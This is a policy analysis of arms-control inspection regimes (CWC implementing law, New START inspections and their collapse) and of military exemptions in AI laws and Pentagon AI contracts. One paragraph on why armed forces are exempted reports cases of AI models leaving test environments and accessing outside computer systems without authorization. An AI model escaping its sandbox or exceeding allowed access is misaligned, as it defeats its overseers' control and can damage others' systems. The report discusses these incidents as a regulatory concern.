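Before ratification, the Heritage Foundation wanted a new chemical treaty modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have let the United States keep chemical weapons and exempted it from intrusive inspections. Congress did not get a different treaty, but section 6727 gives the President a domestic version of the inspection exemption.

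The United States has reason to worry about a counter-request even though it can refuse one, because it would be embarrassing to demand entry to another country's base and then refuse entry to an American one. Any government that received an American request could also cite section 6727 as a reason to refuse it.

### Samples that may not leave the country

The Act also prohibits sending samples from inspections in the United States to laboratories abroad, according to the U.S. Code. Normally, OPCW inspectors can bring a portable laboratory to the site, or the OPCW can send samples to a network of laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests. In the United States, inspectors can still use the portable laboratory, but samples for further testing have to stay in the country.

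The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets the inspected state protect its secrets by limiting what a laboratory may test for. The American rule goes further by keeping samples out of foreign laboratories. The drawback is that other governments have to trust tests done on the inspected state's own territory. If Iran adopted the same rule, American officials would probably object.

The Act lets the person in charge of a site decide whether its own staff or the inspectors take a sample. This resembles the arrangement critics attacked at Parchin, although under the Act the inspectors could still watch the sampling. An AI agreement with the same rules would leave a data center's operator to copy its own computer logs and would forbid inspectors to take the copies home.

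### Warrants for private sites

In the United States, the main obstacle to inspecting private sites is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. The government must first ask the owner, operator or person in charge for consent, which they may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If they do, the government needs a warrant, and the kind of warrant depends on the inspection.

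For a routine inspection, a judge issues an administrative warrant. The government has to show, among other things, that the plant is subject to routine inspection and that the OPCW selected it under the treaty's procedures, but it does not have to show any wrongdoing.

The government needs a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection. It must show probable cause, meaning enough evidence to reasonably believe that someone is breaking the law. It must also describe exactly what inspectors will search and give the judge the requesting state's reasons. The treaty lets a member request an inspection because it has questions about possible violations, so a valid request can still fall short of probable cause. This is more likely if the requesting state withholds its best intelligence to protect a source.

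*Challenging Challenge Inspections* (Hersey and Ventura, 1998) was written while Congress was still considering legislation to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. It examined exceptions that courts had made to the normal warrant rules, including those for heavily regulated industries, special government needs and national security, and concluded that officials would probably be unable to meet the constitutional requirements for challenge inspections of private businesses and homes.

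Their article dealt with an early bill, and the Act addresses much of their concern about searches without enough evidence by requiring a criminal warrant. But if a judge refused the warrant, the United States would have to either violate its Constitution or break its treaty promise to admit inspectors. Inspectors could also lose time while a judge considered the evidence, even though the Act normally lets the government seek a warrant without the owner present.

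Stockton's study found that government-owned sites raise less of a legal problem than private factories. If the President and the responsible agencies agree to open an army depot, no private owner has a constitutional right to stop them. The President can still refuse under section 6727, but the courts would not require him to. However, agencies have stronger security reasons to keep American bases closed than private factories.

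The company operating a privately built data center on leased Army land could withhold consent to an inspection under a law like this one, even though the government would own the land. Inspectors would then need a warrant. The Army could avoid this by making consent to inspections a condition of the lease, as Stockton recommended for contractors doing national security work.

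## New START inspection limits and the Russian suspension, 2010 to 2026

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, limited inspectors to declared sites and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. The treaty took effect in February 2011, and the two countries inspected each other's nuclear bases until they paused inspections in March 2020. They had made 328 inspections between them by February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in a journal of international law. All of these took place before the pause. Both countries must have used almost their entire quotas, because the combined limit for the treaty's first nine years was 324 and the tenth year had begun only in February 2020. By contrast, no state has ever used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to inspect any site,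 declared or not.

A New START inspection did not require an accusation, so it avoided most of the costs that discourage challenge inspections.

### Ten visits to bases and eight to other sites

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year, divided into two types.

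| | Type One | Type Two |
|---|---|---|
| **Visits a year** | Up to ten | Up to eight |
| **Sites** | Working bases for long-range missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers | Places that hold only non-deployed weapons, such as storage and elimination sites |
| **Main check** | Warheads on one deployed missile, or weapons on bombers | Numbers and types of non-deployed weapons, and whether eliminated ones are really gone |

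START I had allowed 28 inspections a year at 70 sites in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. New START covered 35 sites, all in Russia, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the treaty. The center argued that New START's 18 inspections a year were equivalent to the earlier 28, because one Type One inspection could check data that had taken two inspections under START I. It cited Admiral Mike Mullen, then the top American military officer, who said New START would allow almost twice as many inspections per facility as the earlier treaty.

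START I allowed 0.4 visits per site per year and New START allowed 0.51, an increase of about 29 percent. The rate doubles only if each Type One visit counts as two. Counting them twice is reasonable as a measure of the data that inspectors collected, but with ten visits inspectors could still arrive unexpectedly at only ten bases.

The quota also protected the inspected state by limiting its rival to 18 base inspections a year. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the quota was one way to keep access from reaching a dangerous level.

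### How inspectors counted covered warheads

The inspecting state had to give at least 32 hours' notice before its team of up to ten people landed at an agreed airport, but it did not yet have to name the site. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the team leader announced the type of inspection and the site within four hours of landing. The host then had one hour to freeze activity there. It could not remove missiles, or any closed vehicle large enough to hold one, from the site. Nor could it open closed silo doors or start fitting or removing warheads. The host had up to 24 hours to bring the inspectors to the site.

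An hour leaves little time to take a warhead off a missile, but plenty to delete computer files.

At the base, the hosts declared how many reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) were on each deployed missile. The inspectors then chose one missile to examine. If it was in a silo, they could use satellite positioning receivers the hosts supplied to confirm that they were at the right one. They watched the silo from a short distance, and the hosts had to show that no vehicle or container entering or leaving the area held a reentry vehicle.

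The hosts could prepare the front of the missile out of sight and cover each reentry vehicle. Inspectors could first look at the covers and measure the hard ones. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the front of the missile, from no more than five meters away, and count the covered shapes. If the hosts had prepared the missile out of sight, inspectors could afterward check the room for any reentry vehicle left there.

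Inspectors could count warheads with the covers on because the treaty treated every reentry vehicle on a deployed missile as one warhead, whatever was inside it. This let the hosts hide the design.

Radiation detectors served only to test a claim that some other object on the missile was not nuclear, and the hosts could choose to convince the inspectors by other means. An escort operated the detector, and the inspectors picked the point on the object to measure. First, the escort measured the background radiation twice, at least 50 meters from the missile. If the average background count was *B*, the object passed as non-nuclear when its own average count was no higher than

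**B + 4√B.**

With a background of 100 counts, for example, the threshold would be 140. Such counts normally vary by about the square root of their average, here 10, so a harmless object would almost never exceed the threshold by chance. The hosts could shield the detector from the real warheads nearby, and the test revealed nothing about those warheads.

As under the INF Treaty, the host country screened the inspectors' equipment, and its escorts took all photographs. Inspectors could not use personal electronic devices at the site. Inspectors at a data center would probably need more than measuring tapes and flashlights, so the two sides would have to agree on instruments that neither suspected could be used for spying.

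### What 18 visits could detect

Suppose a country has *N* declared sites, *k* of which are in breach of the treaty, and inspectors visit *n* different sites chosen at random. They could choose C(*N*, *n*) different sets of sites, and C(*N* − *k*, *n*) of those sets contain no site in breach. The chance that they visit at least one site in breach is therefore

**1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n).**

For 35 sites and 18 visits, the results are:

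| Sites in breach | Chance of visiting at least one in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 98% |

These figures assume that inspectors could use any of their visits at any site and never went to the same site twice in a year. They also assume that each breach lasted all year, that the host could not hide it after receiving notice, and that inspectors always recognized it.

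The first assumption is wrong because the treaty divided the quota by type of site. If 15 of the 35 sites were working bases (an invented number), ten visits to bases would have a 67 percent chance of reaching a single base in breach, while eight visits to the other 20 sites would have only a 40 percent chance of reaching a single site in breach.

The last assumption matters more, because a team at a missile base examined the warheads on just one missile and so could visit a base in breach and see nothing wrong. The same formula works for missiles. Suppose a country has 400 deployed missiles, another invented number, and puts one undeclared warhead on each of 40. If inspectors examine ten missiles a year, chosen at random, they have a 66 percent chance of finding at least one of the 40. If only four missiles carry an extra warhead, the chance is about 10 percent a year, or roughly 40 percent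 over five years.

The visits could therefore expose a large violation fairly quickly but easily miss a small one, like Cooper's random choice of rooms at British bases. Real inspectors would do better than these figures if they could use satellites or other intelligence to decide where to look. A host that wanted to cheat also had to make a false declaration about particular missiles and risk inspectors choosing one of them. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) argues that this risk could deter false declarations.

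### How the inspections stopped

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. By August 2022 they had been discussing how to resume them for about a year (Bugos, 2022, *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections*). Meanwhile, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the United States had suspended the two countries' regular talks on nuclear stability.

In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause. On August 8, according to the journal, it notified Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, later called this notice the "trigger" for Russia's response and said it looked like "an outright provocation", according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US*. The journal dates that response to August 9, but Russia's own announcement is dated August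 8.

In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022), Moscow said that it was temporarily exempting its sites from inspection. It gave these reasons:

- Western sanctions had ended normal flights between the two countries, and American allies had closed their airspace to planes carrying Russian inspectors.
- Countries on the possible routes had tightened their visa rules for Russian inspectors and crews.
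- American inspectors faced no such obstacles, so resuming visits would give the United States a one-sided advantage.
- COVID-19 was still a danger, with more than 120,000 new cases a day in the United States.

Russia promised to lift the exemption as soon as the two sides solved these problems, and said it remained fully committed to the treaty.

The State Department replied on August 16 that American sanctions did not prevent Russian inspectors from working in the United States, according to *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022). Washington later added that the inspectors had visas and usable routes for their planes, and that they could also take commercial flights. Russia never tested this by announcing an inspection. It had last announced one on February 25, 2020, according to *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (US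 State Department, 2023).

Travel was probably not Russia's main reason for suspending inspections. Four days after the Russian announcement, the US National Intelligence Council judged in a memorandum, *Nuclear Arms Control Takes Back Seat to the War in Ukraine* (2022, declassified in 2024), that Russia had probably acted out of frustration with American military and intelligence support for Ukraine. The council thought Moscow was citing logistics to stall inspections and blame Washington, though it also listed genuine uncertainty about travel as a likely factor. MacDonald (2022), in *Russia’s Suspension of Nuclear Weapons Inspections Is Latest Blow to Arms Control*, suggested instead that Russia might not have wanted Americans at its military sites during a war, especially when the United States was helping Ukraine.

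These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show which mattered more. Russia continued to send data on its forces. The two countries had exchanged 24,296 notifications about the status and location of their weapons by mid-August 2022, and 25,449 by the following February. Russia's continued sharing of data is consistent with either worry about visitors at its bases or a wish to protest without giving up the rest of the treaty.

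Russia was also giving up inspections that it had reason to want. In *Temporary Measures*, published by dfnc.ru, the Russian arms control researcher Dmitry Stefanovich pointed out that Russia needed them to settle an old dispute over American submarine launchers and would eventually want to see new American bombers, submarines and missiles. He added that the United States wanted to see Russia's new Sarmat and Avangard missiles.

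### Whether one clause could close every base

Russia relied on a paragraph in the treaty's protocol that let the inspected state temporarily exempt "appropriate facilities" from inspection "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty". The state had to notify the other side and explain its reason. The paragraph does not mention national security or any other particular ground.

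The United States called Russia's use of the clause invalid. It said the negotiators had intended the clause for cases in which "specific conditions at a specific facility or facilities" made an inspection difficult, and that Russia had cited no such conditions.

Russia's reading has some support in the text. The clause does not limit how many sites a government may exempt or for how long, and it does not require the other side's approval. The words "specific conditions" do not appear in it. A war that closes much of Europe's airspace to Russian planes is plainly exceptional. "Appropriate facilities" could mean either a limited selection of sites or any site that the treaty made subject to inspection.

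The American reading is still stronger. Article XI gave each side a right to inspect, and exempting every site removes that right entirely. It is hard to see how the purpose of such an exemption could be "not inconsistent with the Treaty". Russia's explanation was also mostly about its inspectors' travel to the United States, which had nothing to do with conditions at Russian bases. Russia said it would end the exemption only when other countries, including American allies outside the treaty, had removed their restrictions, so the exemption could last indefinitely.

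If the United States was keeping Russian inspectors out, Russia had a more suitable remedy under international law, which allows a state to respond to another's breach with proportionate, reversible countermeasures. The United States did this itself the following year. Russia could also have made a narrower and better argument under the clause. It later complained that Ukraine, with American help, had tried to strike some of the bases that American inspectors wanted to visit. That danger would have been specific to those bases and might have justified closing them to inspectors for a time.

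The treaty left such disputes to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, made up of representatives of the two governments, and no court or council had the power to settle them. The commission was due to discuss inspections in Cairo in late November 2022, but Russia called off the session the day before (Bugos, 2022, *Russia Delays Meeting on New START*). Having the better legal argument therefore did not get inspectors into Russian bases. A future agreement could limit the damage from such a clause by capping the number of exempt sites and setting an end date for each exemption. It could also require the inspected state to offer other evidence of compliance, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

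### The suspension of the treaty

On January 31, 2023, the United States formally accused Russia of breaking New START, citing the refusal of inspections and the canceled meeting. *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (Axios, 2023) reports that this was the first such accusation. Three weeks later, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation but not withdrawing. The suspension took effect on February 28. Russia stopped sending data and most notifications but said it would keep to the limits on weapons and continue to announce missile launches.

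The two governments' main arguments appear below. Bugos (2023), in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, sets out most of them.

| Russia | United States |
|---|---|
| Sanctions and travel restrictions kept Russian inspectors out | Inspectors had visas, air routes and commercial flights |
| The United States had converted 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52H bombers to non-nuclear use in ways Russia could not confirm | It had exhibited the converted items, and Russia could examine them as the treaty allowed |
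| Ukraine had tried to attack Russian nuclear bases with American help, so requests to inspect them were "openly cynical" | The war did not excuse Russia from the treaty |
| American policy sought Russia's "strategic defeat", a fundamental change from the circumstances of 2010 | The suspension was legally invalid and Russia remained bound |

Russia's complaint about converted weapons predated the war by years, and inspections were one of the best ways to resolve it. The argument about attacks on bases is a more persuasive reason to fear inspectors, because a visitor who learned how Russia protected a bomber base could, in principle, help Ukraine strike it. But that was a reason to keep Americans out of particular bases, not to withhold data that Russia had sent for 12 years.

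Russia's broadest argument was that circumstances had fundamentally changed. International law rarely accepts this as a reason to stop performing a treaty, and Russia had started the war its argument relied on. New START let either side withdraw but did not provide for suspension. Suspension still suited Russia because it could stop the inspections without openly abandoning the treaty's limits.

The United States responded in stages. It withheld its own data on March 30, 2023, but published the totals for its forces in May. From June 1, it stopped sending notifications about its missiles and launchers, withheld flight data from missile tests, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and crews, along with the standing clearance for their aircraft. It described all four measures as reversible if Russia returned to compliance.

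Until June 2023, the United States could say that Russian inspectors were free to come. It then began barring them in response to Russia's refusal to allow inspections, so neither country could inspect the other.

The loss mattered because Russia was close to the warhead limit. In its last declaration, for September 2022, it reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one fewer than the treaty allowed. In its report for 2024, the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not made large-scale increases above the treaty's limits. The department also said that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of the year. It could not certify that Russia was complying, but it did not find that the violations threatened American national security.

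Satellites cannot count the warheads inside a closed missile. Inspectors could check the declarations that the two sides made through data and notifications, although the department acknowledged that inspections would not have removed all doubt. Inspecting ten missiles a year would have been unlikely to reveal a handful of extra warheads. Without inspections, data or notifications, the United States could still rule out a large breach but not a small one.

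### After the treaty expired

New START expired on February 5, 2026, after the two countries had used the one five-year extension that the treaty allowed. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked about a future agreement. Such a deal would have run out in August, and nobody has reported that it included inspections.

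Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time. Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'Better' Became the Enemy of the Good"). The newspaper's source said in August that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. In November, Russia and its allies in a regional security pact said they regretted that nobody had put the offer into effect, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

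Keeping the treaty's limits would not by itself have brought inspectors back. Russia had promised to respect those limits after suspending the treaty in 2023, but it had still kept inspectors out of its bases.

Putin, President Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the same Russian state outlet. Public accounts of the meeting mention no arrangement for inspections.

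By early December 2026 nothing had replaced the New START inspections. Each country depends on its satellites and other intelligence to watch the other's long-range nuclear forces, and the treaty's ban on interfering with those satellites has also lapsed. Agreements from 1988 and 1989 provide for advance notice of missile launches and major exercises, but they do not give inspectors access to bases. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). He expected the negotiations to take a long time once they began.

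## Military exemptions in AI laws and agreements, 2021 to 2026

Governments wrote the first general laws and agreements on AI while the United States and Russia were losing access to each other's missile bases. Most of these laws and agreements exclude military use. None provides for foreign inspectors, so the exemptions only keep out a country's own regulators and auditors. Negotiators of a future AI treaty might still copy the wording of these exemptions, some of which would be very hard to apply to a data center.

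### What "exclusively" means in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 2(3), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts AI systems to the extent that they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to private contractors as well as armies.

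"Exclusively" refers to the purpose of the sale or use. It doesn't matter who owns the system or where it is located, so a company's customer service chatbot would be covered by the law even if its servers stood on army land. Because of the words "where and in so far", the same software can be exempt when an intelligence agency uses it and covered when a hospital does.

Many AI systems have both civilian and military uses. The table is based on *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Recitals are explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles.

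| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a system only for military use | No |
| A company sells a system for both military and civilian use | Yes, and the company must comply, but armed forces can still use the system outside the Act |
| An army adopts a system sold for civilian or police use | Not to the army's use |
| Police or a civilian body use a military system, even temporarily | Yes, and the new user must make sure the system complies |

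A company therefore cannot exempt a commercial product by finding one military customer for it. But the company's duties do not let a regulator see how the military customer uses the product.

The Act's exclusion also covers systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for defense or national security. For example, an American intelligence system that sends its analysis to a European ally would be exempt.

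The boundary is least clear between intelligence work and policing. National security work is exempt, but law enforcement is not, and the Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing "threats to public security". A system that looks for terrorist suspects could serve either purpose. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, argues that the difficulty of separating national from public security might limit the exception's effect. However, the agency using the system will usually be the first to decide which category applies, and it has a reason to choose the exempt one.

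### Whether the exclusion covers the model

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act mentions only "AI systems". A chatbot and a targeting tool are both AI systems, and the same general-purpose model can run both. Two other exclusions in Article 2, for scientific research and for work done before a product reaches the market, mention both "AI systems" and "AI models". Because the drafters included models in those exclusions but not in this one, the better reading is that the military exclusion does not cover models.

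A company that offers an AI model commercially in Europe has duties under the EU AI Act, even if it also supplies the model to a defense ministry. It must document the model and, if the model is among the most powerful, test it for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In some circumstances, the European Commission can demand access to the model to evaluate it.

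However, the Commission would evaluate the commercial version. The ministry might have retrained its copy on secret data or removed the refusals that stop the commercial version from helping with an attack. Tests of the commercial version would then reveal little about the ministry's copy, and Article 2(3) would exempt the system built on that copy.

It is less clear whether the model rules cover a model made only for a defense ministry. They apply when a company places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", and a sale to a ministry could meet that definition. But Article 2(3) begins by protecting member states' powers over national security, whatever type of organization carries out the work. A government would surely rely on that sentence, and it would be odd to exempt a secret system but require its maker to document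 the model inside it.

If a government trained a model itself and never sold it, the EU's rules for AI models would not apply, even without a military exemption, because nobody would have placed the model on the market.

### From "military" to "national security"

The exclusion was much shorter at first. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to leave out systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". That November Slovenia, which was chairing the member states' negotiations, proposed to exempt national security as well.

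The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties group, complained that the reasons given for the Slovenian text left the limits of the exclusion unclear. ECNL (2022) asked whether the exclusion would cover a product that a private company developed without a government contract to sell only to armed forces. It also asked about military activities that do not involve lethal force, such as peacekeeping and conflict prevention.

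The military exclusion in the final Act is broad. It covers systems that private companies put on the market for military purposes, even without a prior contract, and it is not limited to activities that involve lethal force.

In December 2022 the member states agreed on a version of the exemption without the word "exclusively". That version would have exempted any military use and any sale for military use. The European Parliament kept the Commission's narrower wording in its draft. According to Verfassungsblog, the two sides settled on the present text in the last stage of their talks. The governments got defense, national security and private contractors added to the exemption, but the word "exclusively" stayed, so a company that sells to both military and civilian markets still has to comply.

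The analysis on Verfassungsblog argues that the AI Act's exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government that makes telecommunications companies hand over data to its intelligence agencies cannot escape EU law simply by citing national security. A later ruling could narrow the exclusion in the same way. But the court was interpreting an existing privacy law, and the EU is generally free to regulate less than its treaties allow. The case law is therefore a better argument that the EU could have covered private contractors than that it had to.

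In July 2026, the EU amended other paragraphs of Article 2 of the Act but left the military exclusion unchanged. It also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so for now civilian companies are also free of many of the rules from which armed forces are exempt.

### The Council of Europe and the UN panel

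The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the EU. It opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The convention treats defense differently from national security, excluding "matters relating to national defence" entirely. The phrase comes from the organization's 1949 founding statute, which keeps defense out of all its work, so the exclusion isn't evidence that the negotiators thought military AI was safe or already well regulated.

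The national security exemption is optional. A member "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. This is stricter on paper than the EU exclusion, which sets no such condition, but in practice each member judges whether its own intelligence agencies comply. Members report to a conference of the parties on how they carry out the convention, and each sets up its own oversight body.

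In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and limited its mandate to the non-military domain. The panel can presumably discuss a commercial model that an army also uses, but not what the army does with it. It reviews research and has no power to visit laboratories or data centers, so including military AI in its mandate would not have given it access to bases.

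### Declarations that cover military AI

Governments have dealt with military AI mainly in political declarations, which are not legally binding. The United States launched one in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. Its endorsers agree to review the legality of military AI, test it rigorously and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. They also agree that the methods, data and documentation behind these systems should be "auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Each military therefore audits itself, and no endorser has promised to share the results with other endorsers.

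A separate series of international summits has lost the support of China and the United States. Both backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the document produced in Seoul in 2024. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States did.

Even full support for these documents would not have led to inspections, because none of them provides for any. They contain promises about conduct but, unlike the Stockholm Document of 1986, give other states no right to check whether those promises are kept.

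### Whether the White House auditors would see classified work

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

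The companies promised four layers of protection for their frontier models: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor or evaluator is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

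The accord does not mention classified, military or intelligence work. Neither do the deadlines the White House announced in December, as listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies are to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The deadlines include no date for the auditors to finish.

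The promise arguably includes classified work, because it covers the companies' models "during training and deployment" and makes no exception for any customer. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On this reading, the promise would apply to any of the companies' models deployed on those networks.

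But a company cannot let an auditor into such a network on its own authority. The auditor would need a security clearance and a reason to see the particular information, and the government decides on both. The accord does not commit the government to approving either. Without that commitment, auditors will probably see a model as it leaves the company but little of what happens to it afterward. They could test the model and examine how the company trained it, but not check whether monitoring still worked on the military's network or whether an agency had changed the model.

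The government could arrange more access. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the December deadlines with the companies. His office could help a few auditors get security clearances, as agencies already do for accountants and engineers. But it also has an interest in keeping intelligence work secret, and nothing published so far shows whether it will help.

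The accord's loose wording makes this harder to judge. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the text. She also warns that customers may mistake a narrow audit for approval of the whole system. A company could publish a favorable report on its commercial service alone, and readers might assume that it also covered the Pentagon's version. The simplest remedy would be to require auditors to state whether they examined classified deployments. This would reveal no secrets about companies whose agreements are already public.

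An executive order of June 2 led to a confidential, voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. In a September 9 letter posted by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it. People who have not seen the framework cannot tell whether it covers models used for classified work.

The same month as the executive order, Trump also signed a directive on AI in national security, which replaced a memorandum by President Biden. American rules for AI in civilian agencies had already excluded national security systems under both presidents. California's 2025 frontier AI law does not count lawful federal government activity as a source of "catastrophic risk".

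### Why governments exempt their armed forces

Recital 24 gives two main reasons for the EU exclusion. The first is that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU's founding treaty. The second is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI used in the context of lethal force and other military activities.

The first reason is strong within the EU. Member states never gave the EU control of their intelligence agencies, and a product safety law would have been an inappropriate way to take it. Civilian rules can also be poorly suited to military work. Requiring a bank to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system makes sense, but the same requirement would defeat many intelligence operations.

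The second reason is only partly convincing. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians whatever technology an army uses, and many states must review whether new weapons are lawful. But those states review their own weapons and generally need not publish the findings. The laws of war also hardly cover faults that a model acquires in training.

Such faults have already occurred. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside computer systems without authorization after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which their models also went beyond their test environments. A model with this tendency would still have it when used by an intelligence agency, and it could do more damage on a military network.

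The case for exemption is therefore strongest for what armed forces do with AI. It is much weaker for the safety of the model itself, especially when the public uses the same model. The AI Act comes close to this division by exempting military systems but not commercial models, though this depends on the word "systems" in Article 2(3) rather than on an explicit rule.

### Regulators at home and inspectors from abroad

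An exemption from the AI Act would not stop foreign inspectors admitted under a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, covers military bases whether or not a country's own factory inspectors may enter them. Domestic regulation also does not give rival countries access, so China gains no right to see an American company's model if the European Commission examines it.

The AI Act exempts military systems based on their purpose, and a treaty that copied its wording would be hard to verify. New START inspectors could count warheads under covers without asking what the missile was for. An exemption based on purpose requires someone to establish what a workload is for, and the workload is what the operator of a military data center would want to hide. The inspected state could close a building to inspectors by declaring that everything inside was for defense, and they could not test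 the claim without seeing what the exemption protected.

Keeping the word "exclusively" would help a little. A data center that served both the public and an army would stay open to inspection, so a government would have a reason to move its military computing into a separate building. The move would reduce what Vaynman and Volpe call integration at the civilian site, and inspectors there would see fewer military secrets. But they could not enter the separate building, and the exemption would not limit how many chips the government put in it. A reporting duty like the one for submarine fuel would limit that risk.

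Domestic exemptions could also leave inspectors with fewer records to check. INF inspectors began with declared numbers and checked them. Records that companies keep for regulators, such as a model's documentation and the amount of computation used to train it, could serve as similar declarations for commercial AI. For exempt military systems, the only such records might be classified and held by the government under inspection.

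## Classified contracts and data centers on military bases, 2025 and 2026

Some of these classified records already exist. In 2024 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). By the end of 2026 the department had agreements to run several companies' models on its classified networks, and the Army was offering developers land on its bases for commercial data centers. These deals prevent outsiders from inspecting some, but far from all, of the companies' work.

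### From prototypes to classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit and described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* in September 2026. The government had blacked out many passages to protect military or company secrets.

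The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for military uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Under the contracts, the Pentagon could also brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faced, and give them data for testing their models. In return, the companies would report on how well their models performed and forecast the risks of later models. Google was also to give officials classified and unclassified briefings on how adversaries use AI. An AI company can therefore hold military secrets before any of its models runs on a classified network.

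### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to extend these contracts to its classified networks. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and the company refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

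President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered defense contractors to end all commercial activity with the company and allowed six months for another provider to take over its work, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company therefore had to challenge the designations in two courts.

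| Law | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in Northern California | The judge blocked the designation in March and ruled against it in August |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit | The judges declined to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25 |

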